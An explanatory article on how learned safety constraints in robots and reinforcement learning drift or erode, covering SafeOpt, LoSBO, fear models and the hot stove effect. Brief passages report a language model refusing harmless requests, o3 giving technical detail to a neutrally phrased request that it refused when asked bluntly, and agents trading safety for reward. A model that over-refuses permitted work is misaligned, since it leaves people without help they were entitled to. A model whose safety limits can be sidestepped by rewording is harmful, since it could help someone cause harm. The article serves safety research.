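# Drift and erosion in safety constraints that are learned and updated online

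## What is a learned safety constraint, and what does it mean for one to erode?

A learned safety constraint is a limit on what an automated system may do that is derived from data rather than from a rule someone wrote in advance. For example, a neural network might enforce a learned limit by blocking steering commands that resemble those that preceded past collisions. A lorry's speed limiter is not learned, because an engineer picked the number. Some systems keep revising their learned limits while they operate. Erosion, also called boundary creep, is a change in a learned limit that makes it permit more actions that are actually dangerous.

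### The constrained decision problem

Most of the formal work on learned limits is in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. At each moment the system observes a *state* (for a robot, its position, its speed and the distance to the nearest person) and picks an *action*. It then receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well the task is going. The system chooses actions using a rule called the *policy*, usually a neural network, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward.

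Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the *cost*, which records unsafe events separately from the reward. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, trained a simulated four-limbed runner, among other robots, on such a problem. Its reward grew with the ground it covered, and it incurred a cost of 1 at every time step in which it ran faster than a set speed. The general form of the problem is:

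> choose the policy that maximises expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

Here d is a budget for harm, and both totals usually give later events somewhat less weight than earlier ones. The budget limits expected harm, which is an average, so a policy can stay within it and still cause unsafe events. This is why Coursey and colleagues call it a soft constraint.

In the textbook version, a designer supplies both the cost function and the limit d. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) covers the case where nobody can specify either. Its system infers the constraint from people's comparisons of recorded runs and from labels marking each run as safe or unsafe. An error in the inferred cost then changes the limit actually enforced, even if d stays the same. In a simulated navigation task with a true limit of 20, a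 standard method underestimated the cost, and the policy trained on it settled at a true cost of about 27. Another method, which Li and colleagues suspect of overestimating the cost, settled at about 8 and earned a quarter of the reward that their own method did.

A budget for a whole run does not settle which action to block right now. For that the system needs an estimate of danger for each action. Write gₜ(s,a) for the danger that the system, at time t, estimates for action a in state s, and τₜ for the highest danger it accepts. The *safe set* at time t is then:

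> Sₜ(s) = { a : gₜ(s,a) ≤ τₜ }

The estimate has to cover future violations as well as current ones. For example, a car entering a bend too fast is still on the road but may soon leave it. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that satisfy every constraint now from states in which the policy will keep satisfying them.

The *true limit*, in contrast to the safe set, is the boundary between actions that are in fact safe and those that are not. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) writes it as a label U(s,a), which equals 1 if the action has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step, and 0 otherwise. This standard is strict, and tolerating a small probability would be more practical for a machine working among people. The paper assumes that engineers can supply the label, but in the cases considered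 here nobody has it in full, and the system works from its estimate. A *false-safe action* is one that the estimate allows (gₜ ≤ τₜ) although U = 1.

### Four learned limits

The simplest kind is a danger classifier. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch a learning agent play Atari games for about four hours and block every move that would have caused a catastrophe, such as touching the pursuing coyote in *Road Runner*. They then trained a network, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions and replace the person. Its output score serves as g, and it blocks any move whose score exceeds the threshold. The Blocker prevented all catastrophes in two games where they were simple. In *Road Runner*, it cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, so it still classified some dangerous moves as safe.

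A safety critic estimates the chance of failure further ahead. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) first let simulated robots fail in a practice environment, where falling over or dropping an object did no harm. The critic learned to estimate the danger of each action recursively. The danger is 1 if the robot has already failed, and otherwise it is the average danger of the next state and action, slightly discounted. When the robot moved on to a new task, the critic removed every action whose estimated danger exceeded the threshold. They argued that the limit should be learned because hand-written specifications do not scale to messy, open-ended environments.

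Engineers who tune controllers use a third kind, a certified region around tested settings. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) began with one setting known to fly a real quadrotor. After each trial, a statistical model predicted the performance of every other setting, with an error bar. The safe set contained only the settings whose predicted performance, minus two standard deviations, met a minimum. Since the error bars widen quickly away from the data, the set extended only slightly beyond the settings already flown. The "action" here is the choice of a setting, and low guaranteed performance stands in for danger. The certificate depends on the width of the error bar, and a recent review, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), reports that most practical applications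 set this width by rule of thumb, at two or three standard deviations.

A language model's trained refusals are a less visible limit. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally taught the models behind ChatGPT a "refusal boundary", so that they either complied fully or declined outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. OpenAI's o3 model gave a full technical answer to a neutrally worded question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, then refused a blunter request for the same facts. Under the policy OpenAI later adopted, the full answer was a false-safe action. Nobody can read g or τ directly from such a model, because training encodes both in the same weights. An outsider can instead measure the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines.

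### Why the limits keep changing

Freezing a learned limit at deployment would rule out drift, but operators often have good reasons to keep updating it. One is that the initial data cover too little. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a real machine has to behave acceptably while it learns, so it explores little and its logs may cover only a small part of the situations it could meet. Further data can tighten a limit as well as relax it. In the navigation task of Li and colleagues, a cost model that stayed fixed after its initial training led to a true cost of 22.7, above the limit of 20, while the version that kept learning from newly labelled runs led to a true cost of 18.5.

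The physical system and its environment also change. Motors and joints wear in ways that the sensors do not show, and pumps lose efficiency. Coursey and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that meets unfamiliar terrain while its own parts degrade. A limit fitted to the rover a year ago no longer describes it accurately.

Too much caution also makes a system less useful, and this is probably the problem operators notice most often. Standard speed limits for robots near people rest on pessimistic assumptions about when the two will be closest, which makes the robots less efficient, according to *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026). Language models can also be too cautious. In *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), a small language model trained on conventional refusals declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. On one test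 of harmless questions with alarming wording, it answered 39 per cent.

### A robot that passes people

Four different events can make a system with a learned limit seem to have become less careful. An invented example helps distinguish them. A robot carries goods through a warehouse and learns how fast it may pass people. Its action is a speed, and its reward is deliveries per hour. The danger estimate g is the probability that the robot could not stop in time if a person stepped into its path, and τ is one in a thousand.

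Real systems come fairly close to this. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025) describes a warehouse robot whose commands pass through a learned safety barrier. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) presents a method for deriving a fixed robot cell's new speeds and protective distances from recorded operator movements, and compares them with the old settings on cycle time and floor space.

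In the example, simple mechanics gives the true limit. It depends on the gap to the person, the person's walking speed, the robot's reaction time and braking, and the error of its sensors, the quantities that *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses for the same purpose. The safety standard ISO 13855 fixes the walking speed at 1.6 metres per second, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains. Suppose the robot reacts in 0.2 seconds, brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and allows 0.2 metres for sensor error. Robot and person both keep moving until the robot has stopped, so at speed v the robot needs a gap, in metres, of:

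> 1.6 × (0.2 + v/2) + 0.2v + v²/4 + 0.2

At 1.2 metres per second that comes to just under 2.1 metres, so the true limit for a person 2.1 metres away is about 1.2 metres per second. The robot has a learned limit instead of this formula, currently a cautious 1.0 metres per second.

*The estimate changes.* After thousands of uneventful passes, an update lowers g for fast passes, which raises the learned limit to 1.4. Speeds between 1.2 and 1.4 are now false-safe. A run of near misses could instead have lowered the learned limit to 0.8.

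*The threshold changes.* The estimate stays the same, but a manager or an automatic rule raises τ to one in a hundred, and the limit again comes out at 1.4. Someone standing in the aisle could not tell the two cases apart, but a bad estimate needs retraining, while a bad threshold needs to be reset. Saunders and colleagues describe a threshold that starts out very strict and rises until the agent can learn its game. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), the learned danger estimate stays fixed during operation while the threshold tightens after prediction errors and relaxes when predictions hold. OpenAI made a comparable change by hand when it rewrote its policy on illicit requests. The test used to be whether a user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and it is now whether the answer would materially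 help someone do harm.

*The world changes while the learned limit stays fixed.* The robot's tyres wear and its braking force halves. By the same mechanics, the true limit is now about 0.7. Without an update, the learned limit is still 1.0, so every speed between 0.7 and 1.0 has become false-safe.

*The policy exploits an unchanged limit more often.* Suppose the early data contained few crouching workers, so the learned limit wrongly allows 1.5 metres per second beside them. This hardly matters at first, because the robot seldom drives fast in those aisles. With further training on deliveries per hour, the policy finds a faster route through them, and the robot takes it daily. Accidents rise while g, τ and the floor stay the same. If the limit works only as a penalty subtracted from the reward, the policy may exceed it. Anisimov and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that only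 penalise a network for departing from its earlier, safe parameters, because a strong enough reward outweighs the penalty.

### Drift, erosion and a larger safe set

*Drift* is any change in the learned constraint over successive updates, whether in g or τ, and whether looser or tighter. *Erosion* is drift that enlarges the false-safe part of the safe set. The worn tyres make the limit outdated, and the quick route increases exposure to an old error. Both are dangerous, but neither is erosion, because the constraint itself hasn't changed. An accident count combines the effects of all three, so it can't isolate erosion. A cleaner measure is to hold the world fixed and compare what share of the same known unsafe cases each version of the constraint permits.

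Researchers already report this share for single versions of a system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) reports that, in one robot test, a safety critic misclassified 8.0 per cent of unsafe episodes as safe, against 16.8 per cent for a rival predictor. Those figures compare two methods at one moment, whereas erosion would appear as a rise in this share over successive updates to a single system.

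By this definition, a safe set can grow without the constraint eroding. If the warehouse robot's limit rises from 1.0 to 1.15, the robot can move faster but still only at safe speeds. A single update from 1.0 to 1.4 would be half sound relaxation and half erosion. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) reports a certified safe set that grew by about 27.7 per cent over twelve rounds of learning in simulation, without any violations. Kim and Kim found mostly sound relaxation with some erosion when they trained the same language model on explanations alone, without the stock phrases of refusal. The model answered 71 per cent of the harmless but alarming questions, up from 39 per cent. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2 per cent on one benchmark and rose from 2 to 6 per cent on another.

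An update can also shrink the safe set overall while eroding the constraint where people could get hurt. For example, it may forbid harmless speeds in empty aisles but permit dangerous speeds beside crouching workers.

Judging whether a constraint has eroded requires some knowledge of the true safety limit, which nobody has in full outside a simulator. Claims of erosion in working systems therefore rest on samples of known dangerous cases and are only as reliable as those samples.

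Erosion has two suspected causes. The first is optimization pressure, which pushes the policy, and perhaps the constraint with it, toward the side of the boundary where reward is higher. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a harmless example. In a balancing task that rewarded motion in one direction, the learned safe set expanded in that direction first, then settled at the largest set that was actually safe. The second suspected cause is a scarcity of accidents to learn from. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that safety violations will probably be very rare in a real system's logs, and a constraint that works well makes them even rarer.

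## When is it right for a safe set to grow?

A learned limit can become too tight as well as too loose. In the extreme case, the safe set shrinks until the machine stops moving. Never enlarging the set would prevent erosion, but it would also make every mistaken restriction permanent. Some growth is therefore right, provided the evidence for it is good enough.

### A safe set that shrank to nothing

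Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, produced the extreme case in simulation. In their simplest task, SimplePointBot, an agent had to steer around a block to reach a goal, using only small images. It began with demonstrations, some that reached the goal and some that deliberately violated the constraints. The system used these to train several networks, including one that marked out the safe set and one that estimated constraint violations. The agent then practised by itself, and the system kept retraining the networks on both the demonstrations and the new runs.

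With fewer than 125 demonstrations, the agent never learned to reach the goal. Its first policy failed on most of the new runs, and retraining on those failures shrank the safe set. The agent then ventured less far and failed more often. After 50 updates, the safe set was effectively empty and the agent stayed at its starting position. In a harder version, where the agent controlled its acceleration instead of its velocity, no number of demonstrations tested was enough. A test that counted only false-safe actions would have given this system a perfect score, because a constraint that permits no actions can't permit a dangerous one.

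Their remedy is "optimistic forgetting". The system draws training examples from a replay buffer, a store of its past experience. If the average return over the last 25 runs falls below half of the normalised scale, the system deletes those runs from the buffer. With this change, the safe set grew during practice. SimplePointBot needed only 25 demonstrations, and the acceleration version succeeded with 125.

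Deleting failed runs could also remove examples of constraint violations. In these tasks the agent received −1 for every step until it reached the goal, so a low return shows only that it arrived late or not at all. A run that hit the block can score the same as one that wandered in an empty corner, and the rule deletes both. The network that estimates constraint violations trains on the same buffer, so it loses recent examples of collisions from the places the agent now visits. The demonstrated violations remain, but the method is meant for systems with few demonstrations.

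Quessy and colleagues argue that optimistic forgetting makes the constraint estimate more accurate, but they compare the two versions by return, which can't show whether the regrown safe set allows more collisions. Since the buffer records violations separately from reward, a more careful rule could delete runs that failed without a collision and keep every run that had one.

### The hot stove effect

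Excessive caution can also arise even when there are plenty of demonstrations. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) explored the possibility that learning itself makes people and organisations so often seem averse to risk, a tendency usually explained by temperament and culture. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never again sit on any stove lid, even a cold one.

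The bias arises because a learner that overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, while a learner that underrates an option stays away and collects no evidence to the contrary. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extended the theory to learners that choose a disliked option less often without giving it up entirely, and the bias remained.

A warehouse robot can drive safely at up to 1.2 metres per second, but a faulty sensor reports a near miss at 1.1, and an update lowers the learned limit to 1.0. The robot never drives at 1.1 again, so it can't collect the safe runs that would expose the fault. If the update had instead raised the limit to 1.4, the robot would have driven at 1.4 and might have found evidence that the limit was too high.

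The hot stove effect therefore predicts drift towards caution, the opposite of erosion. How much it offsets erosion depends on how soon a bad option does visible harm. A stove burns at once, but a slightly excessive speed may produce thousands of uneventful passes before anyone is hurt, and until then the overrated option also goes uncorrected.

### How SafeOpt enlarges a safe set

To correct its estimate of an underrated option, the learner has to try that option again, ideally without causing harm. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents the SafeOpt algorithm for this purpose. One motivating case was choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice can be painful. Similar treatments tend to have similar effects, so the algorithm starts with treatments known to be safe and gradually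 expands to similar ones.

SafeOpt relies on a Gaussian process, the kind of model with error bars that Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used in 2015 to tune their quadrotor. Here it predicts the *safety margin* m(a) of a setting a, which is zero or more if the setting is safe and negative if it isn't. The model assumes that nearby settings have similar margins, and a formula called the kernel specifies how quickly the similarity fades with distance. A measurement narrows the error bar at the tested setting and, to a lesser degree, at its neighbours. For every setting the model supplies a best estimate μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a), which give a lower and an upper bound:

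> l(a) = μ(a) − βσ(a)  and  u(a) = μ(a) + βσ(a)

The number β sets how cautious the bounds are. The algorithm then repeats a short cycle:

1. It starts with a *seed set* of settings that are safe according to prior knowledge.
2. It computes the bounds from all measurements so far.
3. It admits a new setting a if some setting z already in the safe set satisfies l(z) − L|z − a| ≥ 0. Here L, the Lipschitz constant, is the steepest rate at which the margin can change from one setting to another.
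4. It lists the safe settings that might perform best and those that might extend the safe set, and tests the one with the widest error bar.

The rule in step 3 follows from two inequalities. The true margin at z is at least l(z), and it can drop by at most L|z − a| between z and a. So m(a) ≥ l(z) − L|z − a| ≥ 0, and the new setting is safe. To find settings that might extend the safe set, the algorithm applies the same rule with the optimistic bound u(z) in place of l(z).

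Step 4 counteracts the hot stove effect. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig explain in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) that early tests fall almost entirely at the edge of the safe set, because uncertainty is usually greatest there. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that also stayed inside the safe set but always picked the setting with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. The simpler method sometimes got stuck because it never tested poor-looking settings at the edge that would have opened up better ones.

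They also tested SafeOpt on film recommendations, counting a film as unsafe if the user had rated it below the average of all ratings. For a user who loved *Return of the Jedi*, the fourth suggestion from an algorithm without a safety rule was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which was unsafe, while SafeOpt's first four suggestions were all safe. Across users, and on recorded data from spinal stimulation in rats, SafeOpt made unsafe choices very rarely.

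Berkenkamp and colleagues applied the method to a real quadrotor and allowed safety limits to be set separately from performance. Separate limits matter in robotics because an aggressive controller may follow its path closely on average and still overshoot. In one series of 30 experiments, the algorithm tested no setting below the safety threshold, although the range it searched included settings certain to cause a crash.

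*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) presents StageOpt, which separates the two aims of step 4 by first enlarging the safe set and then looking for the best setting inside it. In clinical tests of spinal cord stimulation, StageOpt explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found a better treatment. Careful testing at the edge of the safe set can therefore recover options that experts have been avoiding.

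### A certificate for the warehouse robot

The robot that passes people shows how much depends on L. The setting is its speed, and the margin is the actual distance to the person minus the distance the robot needs. Suppose the person stands 2.27 metres away. By the braking formula given earlier, the robot needs 1.77 metres at 1.0 metre per second, which leaves a margin of 0.5 metres. Suppose also that the robot has tested this speed so often that the lower bound on the margin is also 0.5 metres.

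With an assumed L of 1, the rule admits every speed up to 1.5 metres per second, because 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0. An engineer could easily arrive at this L from trials at very low speeds, where each extra metre per second adds about 1 metre to the required distance.

However, the required distance grows faster at higher speeds. At 2 metres per second, each further metre per second adds about 2 metres. If the robot might drive that fast, L has to be 2, and the same test assures safety only up to 1.25 metres per second. Speeds from 1.25 to 1.5 may be false-safe. The formula puts the true limit at about 1.32, so speeds between 1.32 and 1.5 are false-safe. At 1.5, the robot would be about 0.3 metres short of the distance it needs.

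With the correct L, growth is slower but sound. A second test at 1.25 would find a margin of about 0.11 metres and raise the limit by another 0.05 metres per second. Further tests would raise the limit towards 1.32 in ever smaller steps, but never above 1.32.

### The proof and the ratchet

Sui and colleagues proved in 2015 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting SafeOpt tests during a run is safe. The user chooses δ. This is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on expected cost. They also proved that SafeOpt gets close to the best setting it can reach safely from its seed set. A better setting may exist beyond a band of dangerous ones, but no method that avoids all danger could establish that it is safe.

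The guarantee has several conditions. The seed settings must really be safe, L must be at least as large as the steepest true slope, and the measurement noise must stay within known limits. The margin function must also be no rougher than a known number B, which mathematicians define as a bound on the function's norm relative to the kernel. These quantities determine how large β has to be. In the version by Berkenkamp and colleagues:

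> β = B + 4s√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here, s describes the size of the noise, and γ is the most information the measurements so far could have given about the function. The proof also treats the margin as a fixed function, so it doesn't cover a margin that changes as tyres wear.

In the original algorithm, SafeOpt, the safe set never shrinks. For each setting, SafeOpt keeps only the range of values that lies within every error bar so far, so the lower bound can rise but never fall. Later methods often keep the safe set from shrinking too. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) remove the Lipschitz constant L, which they describe as difficult to tune, but they still add each new safe set to the previous one.

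If every condition holds, the ratchet does no harm, because a setting that has entered the set is safe with high probability and later evidence against it would reflect only noise. If a condition fails, a setting admitted by mistake stays in the set. Suppose the robot with the wrong L tests 1.5 metres per second and measures a margin of −0.3. That result can't admit any faster speed, but 1.5 remains in the safe set because the lower bound at 1.0 is still 0.5 and the rule still gives zero. When safety and performance are separate, as in the algorithm that Berkenkamp and colleagues analysed, the final recommendation is the setting in the safe set with the highest guaranteed performance. For a robot rewarded for deliveries, that could be the speed that has just failed its test.

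For their flights, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a more practical version of the algorithm, in which the safe set can shrink. It drops L and recomputes the safe set from the latest error bars, keeping only the seed set permanently. The safety proof still holds under the remaining conditions, but they found it difficult to prove that this version explores everything it safely could. They also fixed the kernel's parameters before the flights. An algorithm that re-estimates those parameters from data it has chosen itself may produce error bars that don't contain the true values.

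### When the error bars are guesses

Engineers rarely use the β that the proof requires, because it often makes the error bars so wide that exploration stops. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, as far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used heuristics instead, such as a fixed β of 2, 3 or 4. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 for their quadrotor. A fixed β can work well in practice, but the mathematical guarantee no longer applies.

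Fiedler and colleagues measured the consequences on artificial functions whose true values they knew. They first tested the error bars alone. For each of 100 random functions, they drew 10,000 sets of noisy measurements and computed error bars with β = 2. On average, the true function fell outside the error bars at one or more points in 2,727 of the 10,000 sets, but this number varied widely between functions.

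They then ran the algorithm itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 tests per run. The true value of B was 10. In the table below, 100 per cent performance means the algorithm found the best setting, and 0 per cent corresponds to the safety threshold.

| Version tested by Fiedler and colleagues | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
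|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B too low (2.5) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B correct (10) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B too high (20) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The averages make the fixed β look better than it is. An engineer has one machine and doesn't know in advance whether it resembles the worst function, on which 2,862 of 10,000 runs broke the safety limit. A formally correct β gives little protection if the B used to calculate it is wrong. With B set too low, 1,338 runs on the worst function had violations, although a δ of 0.01 should have allowed about 100 at most. With B set too high, there were no violations, but about two thirds of the runs never got started. Quessy and colleagues found the same kind of paralysis, with a different cause.

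The row with the correct B is their first repair, Real-β-SafeOpt, which calculates β from a newer and tighter formula. It still needs B, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a usable value from what engineers realistically know about a machine. Their second repair, LoSBO, therefore removes B from the safety rule. After a test at setting x gives a measured margin y, LoSBO admits a setting a if:

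> y − E − L|x − a| ≥ 0

E is a bound on the measurement noise. The Gaussian process now only selects which safe setting to test next, so its errors can waste tests but can't add a dangerous setting to the safe set. If L and E are correct, LoSBO is safe with certainty. In the experiments, E was twice the actual noise bound, because otherwise a noisy reading close to the limit could look like a violation and trigger a needless emergency stop.

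LoSBO's perfect record depends on a good value of L. For the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function and added 10 per cent, which nobody tuning a real machine could do. They acknowledge that any tests used to estimate L would themselves have to be safe. They argue that engineers can judge a rate of change more easily than an abstract norm. That is true of the warehouse robot, where the braking formula gives L directly, but it is less clear for a limit learned from camera images. LoSBO also still never removes a setting from the safe set, so with an L of 1 it would admit 1.5 metres per second permanently.

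### Safe sets that can contract

A mistaken enlargement of a safe set does less harm if the set can shrink again. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) presents such a set for robots with approximately known physics. The model has a known part and an unknown *disturbance*, which stands for everything the known part leaves out, such as unusual airflow. A Gaussian process learns a range that probably contains the disturbance in each state.

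The system then computes the safe set by solving a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent. At every moment the opponent picks the worst disturbance in the learned range, and the controller picks its best response. The value V(x) is the smallest distance to failure that the controller can guarantee from state x onwards, and the safe set contains the states where V(x) ≥ 0. While V is positive, the learning policy can take any action. When V reaches zero, a computed safe action overrides the policy.

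As data accumulate, the learned range of disturbances usually narrows and the safe set grows. If the range becomes too narrow to contain the real disturbance, the enlarged set may include states from which the robot will crash. Between updates, the framework checks its model by comparing the robot's measured motion with the predicted range. When confidence in the model falls to a preset minimum, the safe action takes over before the robot reaches the edge of the safe set. Fisac and colleagues proved that, for any α ≥ 0, the safe action can keep the robot inside the smaller region where V(x) ≥ α as long as the disturbance estimate is correct along that region's boundary, even if it is wrong elsewhere.

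They tested the framework on a small quadrotor that learned to follow a vertical path near the ground without ever crashing. Then they switched on a fan, a disturbance it had never experienced. The online check made the quadrotor back away from the region where its model had failed. Without the check, the fan could drive it into the ground despite a robust safety policy.

The check uses the difference between predicted and actual motion, which a robot can measure continuously, so it doesn't have to wait for an accident. This makes it promising when accidents are rare, at least for errors about how the machine moves. It helps less when the motion is as predicted but the system misjudges what is dangerous, because Fisac and colleagues assume a fixed and correct definition of failure. The calculations also become very demanding as the number of variables grows, and their examples are deliberately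 small.

If the relevant change can be measured, the model can include it as an input. Berkenkamp and colleagues add such *contexts*, for example the battery level or the weather, to the Gaussian process. Each context then has its own safe set, which may be smaller when the battery is low. If the algorithm can't certify any setting as safe in a new context, it can stop and prompt an expert for input.

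Worn tyres are harder to handle because the robot may have no sensor for tyre wear. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) deals with such hidden changes. It assumes that conditions stay the same for some minimum time before they change, and that the algorithm does not measure what has changed. The region that the algorithm can safely reach changes when conditions do. The method also assumes that a backup controller is available to keep the vehicle safe.

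*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) includes time in the model for problems that change over time, a setting it describes as "still under-explored". With this kind of kernel, two measurements become less related as the time between them grows. Old tests gradually count for less and the error bars widen again, so a speed certified last year can drop out of the safe set unless the robot tests it again.

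This expiry protects against worn tyres, but it can also bring back the hot stove effect. A robot that seldom drives near its limit would lose its highest speeds from the safe set even if nothing about it had changed. It could then no longer test those speeds directly and would have to work back up to them from slower ones. An engineer has to match the rate of expiry to how fast the machine changes and how often it can test its limits.

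## Why do learning systems forget dangers they have learned to avoid?

Once a system has learned to avoid a danger, its new data rarely include that danger. Where its training data run out, an ordinary neural network still produces a definite estimate of danger, and that estimate can move in either direction as training on other cases changes the network's weights. A Gaussian process that accounts for time guards against this because its error bars widen where its data are old, which makes its estimates more cautious.

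### The avoidance loop

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, gave the first clear statement of the problem, in a paper that began circulating in 2016. The loop runs as follows:

1. The system meets a danger and records it.
2. Training on that record teaches the policy to stay away.
3. New experience now contains almost no dangerous cases, and the old ones drop out of the replay buffer or shrink to a tiny share of it.
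4. Further training changes the network's weights. If the estimate of danger falls, hardly any example remains to correct it.
5. The policy returns to the danger, and the resulting accident puts the danger back into the data.

They compared this to a self-driving car that had to hit a few pedestrians every so often to remember that it shouldn't.

Suppose near misses at 1.4 metres per second have brought the warehouse robot's speed limit down to 1.1. For the next year it passes people at 1.1 or less, with almost no near misses. Each retraining on those passes adjusts weights that also determine the danger estimate at 1.4. Since nearly all the labels are "safe", the estimate at 1.4 will probably fall too, and the limit will gradually rise again.

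In the hot stove effect, the same gap in the data instead leads to lasting caution, if the learner's estimate of an avoided option doesn't change. This is true of a system that keeps a separate table entry for every state, and Lipton and colleagues note that such a system never forgets what it has learned about its surroundings. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so its estimate for one state can change without any new evidence about that state. Engineers can't simply do without shared weights, because they also let a network apply what it learned from a near miss with one crouching worker to the next one.

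Dangerous cases lose most of their influence on training well before they disappear. In a Pong experiment described below, roughly 1 observation in 100,000 was dangerous once the agent had learned to avoid the danger. At that rate, a replay buffer of a million observations holds about 10 dangerous ones. If each training step draws 32 observations at random, the chance of drawing at least one dangerous case is:

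> 1 − (1 − 0.00001)³² ≈ 0.00032, or about 0.03 per cent

So the network goes about 3,100 training steps between reminders on average. These settings are ordinary; Saunders and colleagues used the same buffer and batch sizes for an agent that played *Space Invaders*.

If a policy avoids a danger completely, a buffer that holds the latest million observations loses its last dangerous case a million observations later. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) saw similar timing when a change of task caused the forgetting, in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated car kept an old parking skill until new data began to overwrite the old data in a million-item buffer. A larger buffer only delays the problem. Even if a system keeps all its data, 1,000 dangerous cases met early on, with none afterwards, make up just 1 in 100,000 of its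 observations after 100 million.

### Adventure Seeker and the fear model

Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, *Adventure Seeker*, to show the loop. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn, the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise, and earns a reward equal to their new height. A player who moves past either end falls off, and the game ends. Under a good policy, the player climbs nearly to the top and steps back whenever they get too close to the edge.

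The learner was a deep Q-network, which estimates the total future reward Q(s,a) of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. It soon learned a good policy that avoided falling, but with further training it began to move right every time and went over the edge. In Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the same kind of network ended up failing at a constant rate. Larger penalties for falling don't solve this, because a penalty affects training only while examples of it remain in the replay buffer.

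Their remedy was a second network, the *fear model*, which estimates F(s), the probability that state s will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. After every catastrophe, the system moves the last few states before it into a danger buffer and earlier states into a safe buffer. The danger buffer can be permanent because catastrophes are few. The fear model trains on batches drawn half from each buffer, so a batch of 32 always contains 16 dangerous states, however rare catastrophes have become.

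The fear model also changes what the main network learns. Leaving out discounting, an ordinary Q-network adjusts its estimate for an action towards the reward r plus the best estimate available in the next state s′. With the fear model, the target becomes:

> r + max Q(s′,a′) − λF(s′)

The penalty's strength, λ, was 40 in *Adventure Seeker*, where a turn on the hill earned at most 1. The penalty now applies whenever training uses a state that looks dangerous, even if the main buffer contains no falls. With this change, every agent stopped falling within 14 games.

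Lipton and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, having the main network replay catastrophes more often than other experience, but it did no better than the ordinary network. They suspected that the agent needs to recognize a danger zone around the catastrophe, and their observations in Cart-Pole were consistent with this. In unsuccessful runs, the fear model reacted only in the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to recover. In successful runs, it often gave intermediate scores of 0.1 to 0.5. Replaying the failure itself may therefore teach the network mostly about moments when it can no longer recover. However, they report the replay comparison only briefly, and later work is more favorable to replay.

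The results on Atari games were less consistent. In *Asteroids*, the fear model reduced deaths and raised the score. In *Seaquest*, the score rose but the death rate stayed about the same, possibly because the agent had found a way to trade deaths for points. A fear model that only subtracts from reward can't prevent this, because enough points can outweigh the penalty.

The penalty also reduces performance somewhat, and Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε. This guarantee is useful where good policies stay far from danger, but weak for a warehouse robot that has to pass people all day, because its ε is large.

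### Switching off learning in Pong

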